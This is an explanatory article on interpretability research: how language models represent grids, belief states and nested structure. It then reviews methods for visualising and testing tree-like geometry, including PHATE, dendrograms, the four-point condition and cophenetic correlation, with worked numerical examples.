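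Models often fail to use the grid for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues gave open-weight models a random walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down". Accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid reached only about 40%, although the activations encoded the grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

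*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that worked examples from other grids raised accuracy on a similar task, although a linear probe could read the layout equally well without them. Removing what the probe found hurt performance more when the prompt included examples, so the model was relying on it more. The researchers gave the probe two dimensions for a flat grid but four for a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join. A torus combines two rings, and each ring needs two dimensions.

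### Beliefs in a triangle

The triangle comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The best possible predictor sees only the tokens, so it keeps a belief, which is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states. After token x, it updates the belief to

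η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state.

One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The first explanation is twice as likely, so a random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also 1, it must be the random digit, and the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

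Three probabilities that add up to 1 describe a point in a triangle, so a flat plot can show every possible belief without distortion. For another three-state process, called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from a transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations formed the same fractal. To check for overfitting, they fitted the map to 20% of the data and plotted the rest, which still showed the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

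Each extra hidden state adds a dimension. Another of their processes needed four dimensions, so no flat picture of its beliefs could be exact, and the researchers also compared distances. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. For text drawn from one of two Mess3 sources, Ray, Riechers and Shai needed five dimensions and drew them as two three-dimensional views. A linear map recovered the beliefs on new text with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network.

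Such shapes are harder to find in a model trained on ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, found 13 candidate triangles and tetrahedra in Gemma-2-9B. In five of them, a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of the three control shapes, built from random groups of features, passed this test. Steering the model with the shapes gave less conclusive results, because most candidates did no better than the controls.

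### Why a stack does not fit

To predict the next closing bracket in a nested string, a model has to know which brackets are open and in what order. This list is called a stack. With two types of bracket nested up to three deep, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks. They form a binary tree, because removing the most recent bracket from a stack gives its parent.

In an ambiguous language, a predictor may need a probability for every possible stack. With 15 stacks, the possible probability distributions fill a 14-dimensional shape. With 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, there are more than 10 trillion stacks, and with no depth limit there are infinitely many. Each stack can have its own point on a plane, but if there are four or more stacks, any linear map to the plane gives some different distributions the same point.

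A real model may use a compressed summary or store something else. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), a transformer processed strings of parentheses, for which the number still open would be a sufficient summary. The model kept the whole preceding string instead of reducing it to this number. The string accounted for about 97% of the variance in the model's activations, while the number accounted for at most 42%.

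### Other ways to display a tree

Some displays avoid projection altogether, while others bend the space or divide the tree among several plots. Each keeps some features of the data and can mislead about others:

| Display | What it keeps | What it loses or invents |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map of distances | every distance between two points | the tree is hard to see unless the rows are in a suitable order |
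| Minimum spanning tree | the shortest set of links joining all the points | most of the distances; it draws a tree for any data |
| Dendrogram | the order in which groups merge | uneven branch lengths; it draws a tree for any data |
| One projection per split | the contrast between chosen branches | everything else; a fitted axis can separate arbitrary groups |
| t-SNE | close neighbours | the overall layout; it can break a branch into false clusters |
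| UMAP | close neighbours | the overall layout and differences in density |
| PHATE | branches and the paths between them | exact distances and fine detail |
| Poincaré disc | tree distances, if the edges are long enough | legibility near the rim |

A heat map is the safest starting point because it shows every pairwise distance as a coloured cell. For a 20-word sentence, it shows 190 distances, while a minimum spanning tree keeps only 19. Nava and Wyart use heat maps to show inner products for their taxonomy of organisms, with the theory's prediction next to the values from word2vec and Gemma. The order of the rows needs care, because sorting them by similarity can make even random data appear to form blocks.

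A dendrogram shows the result of starting with each item in its own group and repeatedly merging the two closest groups. The height of each merge is the distance between the two groups it joins. The original items are all leaves, which suits a constituency tree but not a dependency tree, where a word can be an internal node.

Drawing one projection per split keeps the plots linear but spreads the tree across several pictures. A binary tree with 15 nodes needs seven plots, one for each node that has children. In a Pythagorean embedding, a plot along the line between two sibling leaves shows them at their full distance of √2. Nava and Wyart plot their taxonomy of organisms this way. An axis chosen using labels needs to be tested on new words, as any fitted map does.

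The Poincaré disc represents the hyperbolic plane, which has room for a tree's exponential growth, inside an ordinary circle. A node at hyperbolic distance r from the centre appears tanh(r/2) of the way to the rim. If the root is at the centre, each edge has length 2 and the drawing has a radius of 10 cm, the first level below the root is 2.4 cm from the rim, the second 3.6 mm and the third 0.5 mm. An interactive display can move any node to the centre to make its surroundings readable. However, a disc drawn from a known tree shows nothing about a model. Plotting the hyperbolic probe's output on a disc would require another projection, because the probe has 64 dimensions.

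t-SNE and UMAP mainly try to keep each point near its original neighbours. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used UMAP to plot tokens by how strongly each of a small model's 16 attention heads affected their prediction. They acknowledge UMAP's faults and therefore rely only on large-scale patterns that come from points being close in both the plot and the original space. They also trained the model from four different starting points and got similar plots. This is a sensible way to use UMAP, but it does not test whether UMAP can display a tree.

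### PHATE and a tree in 60 dimensions

Moon, van Dijk and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Structure and Transitions in High-Dimensional Biological Data*, designed PHATE to show branching processes, such as stem cells developing into different tissues. It works as follows:

1. Measure the distances between all the points.
2. Turn them into the probabilities of a random walk that mostly steps between close neighbours.
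3. Let the walk take t steps, which smooths out noise and links distant points through chains of neighbours.
4. Compare where walks from different points end up.
5. Arrange the points in two or three dimensions so that their distances match the results of step 4 as closely as possible.

If pₓ lists the probabilities of reaching each point from x in t steps, the distance used in step 4 is

V(x, y) = ‖log pₓ − log p_y‖

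Because of the logarithm, a change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2. Rare long journeys therefore affect the picture, which helps preserve its overall layout.

To test PHATE, Moon and colleagues built an artificial tree in 60 dimensions. The first branch had 100 points that advanced along the first four dimensions. The next branch started where the first ended and advanced along four new dimensions, and so on. The branches were therefore perpendicular, like the edges of a Pythagorean embedding. The researchers then added random noise and extra points at the ends and forks.

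PCA showed the broad shape but not the finer branches. t-SNE broke the tree into pieces and shuffled them. PHATE showed the connected branches, and a separate procedure applied to its output identified all of them correctly. The three plots were compared by eye.

The distance-preservation scores come from a different test, on simulated data on gene activity in cells. Half of the 100 datasets had branches and half had clusters. The score is the rank correlation between distances in the flat plot and distances along the original noiseless structure. PHATE had the highest score in 22 of 24 comparisons among 12 methods, and UMAP came second overall. Moon and colleagues devised both PHATE and the score, which depends on how well a method removes noise as well as how well it preserves distances.

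PHATE may be less useful for a single parse tree. The artificial tree had many points along each branch, so a random walk could follow a branch in small steps, but a parse tree has only one point per word. PHATE's recommended settings base each point's neighbourhood on its nearest five or so neighbours, which is a quarter of the words in a 20-word sentence.

Gong (2026), in *Geometric Patterns of Meaning*, applied PHATE to word vectors from the embedding model Qwen3-0.6B. The plots for English, Chinese and German showed clusters of related words and branches such as work–worker–workplace, while numbers formed a spiral. Gong prefers PHATE to 11 other methods because it balances clusters and branches, and chose the model partly for the same reason, so the plots are weak evidence that language models in general organize words this way. Gong's comparison also doesn't measure how well each method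 recovers a known tree.

### The four-point condition

The distances themselves can show whether data are tree-like, without any plot. For four points w, x, y and z, there are three ways to divide them into pairs and add the distances:

- d(w, x) + d(y, z)
- d(w, y) + d(x, z)
- d(w, z) + d(x, y)

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Conversely, if they are equal for every set of four points, some tree fits all the distances exactly, although it may need extra nodes and edges of unequal length.

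For example, "the", "cat", "often" and "mice" in the dependency tree of "the cat often hears mice" give

- the–cat and often–mice: 1 + 2 = 3
- the–often and cat–mice: 3 + 2 = 5
- the–mice and cat–often: 3 + 2 = 5

The two largest sums are equal, as they should be. The smallest sum pairs "the" with "cat" and "often" with "mice", so these pairs are on opposite sides of the tree. Half the gap between the largest and smallest sums is 1, the length of the edge between "cat" and "hears" that connects the two sides.

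The corners of a 4 × 4 grid fail the test. Neighbouring corners are 3 steps apart and opposite corners are 6, so the sums are 6, 6 and 12.

For a structural probe, the test should use squared distances. In an exact Pythagorean embedding of the chain the–cat–hears–mice, the squared distances give sums of 2, 4 and 4. Plain distances give 2, 2.73 and 2.83, so even an exact embedding would appear to fail the test.

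Gromov hyperbolicity turns the condition into a single number, half the difference between the two largest sums for the four points where that difference is greatest. It is 0 for a tree and 3 for the 4 × 4 grid. For any set of ordinary distances, it can be at most half the longest distance between two points. That limit is also 3 for the grid, so the grid is as far from tree-like as possible by this measure.

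A low value does not prove that a model has found a useful tree, however. Random vectors in 1,024 dimensions are almost equally far apart, so all three sums are nearly the same, typically within a few percent. By this measure, the vectors look like a star with no internal branches. A more informative measure is

(largest sum − middle sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

averaged over all sets of four whose sums are not all equal. It is 0 for an exact tree and about 0.5 for random vectors. For the four corners of the grid it is 1.

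Shuffling the words' names cannot change either score, because neither depends on which word is which. A suitable control is to recalculate the scores after shuffling the values among the words separately in each dimension. Shuffled names do provide a baseline for testing agreement with a particular tree. For each set of four words that the reference tree divides into two pairs, the researcher can check whether the smallest sum gives the same pairs. With shuffled names, the pairs match about a third of the time.

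### When clustering invents a tree

Moon and colleagues warn that some methods fit a tree or clusters to any data, without indicating whether the structure is real. Dendrograms have this problem too. One common check is the cophenetic correlation, which compares the original distances with the heights at which pairs of items first join in the dendrogram. A value of 1 means the dendrogram matches the distances perfectly, apart from any shift or change of scale.

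Suppose that four words have these invented distances:

| | robin | salmon | oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| robin | | 5 | 7 |
| salmon | | | 9 |

Owl and robin merge first, at height 2. If the distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs between them, salmon joins at (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 and oak joins at (8 + 7 + 9)/3 = 8. The dendrogram looks sensible, and the cophenetic correlation is 0.96.

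Randomly reassigning the same six distances to the six pairs of words still gives an average correlation of 0.82, and one assignment in five gives 0.96 again. The original 0.96 is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy among these words. With more words, a real hierarchy is more likely to stand out from the shuffled versions. Shuffling only the names would leave the correlation unchanged, as with the four-point scores, but that shuffle can test whether the merge heights agree with an independent reference tree, such as WordNet.

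A low cophenetic correlation does not rule out a tree either. A dendrogram assumes that all items are leaves at the same distance from the root, an assumption that most dependency trees violate. The exact tree distances for "the cat hears mice" satisfy the four-point condition, but their cophenetic correlation is at most 0.63.
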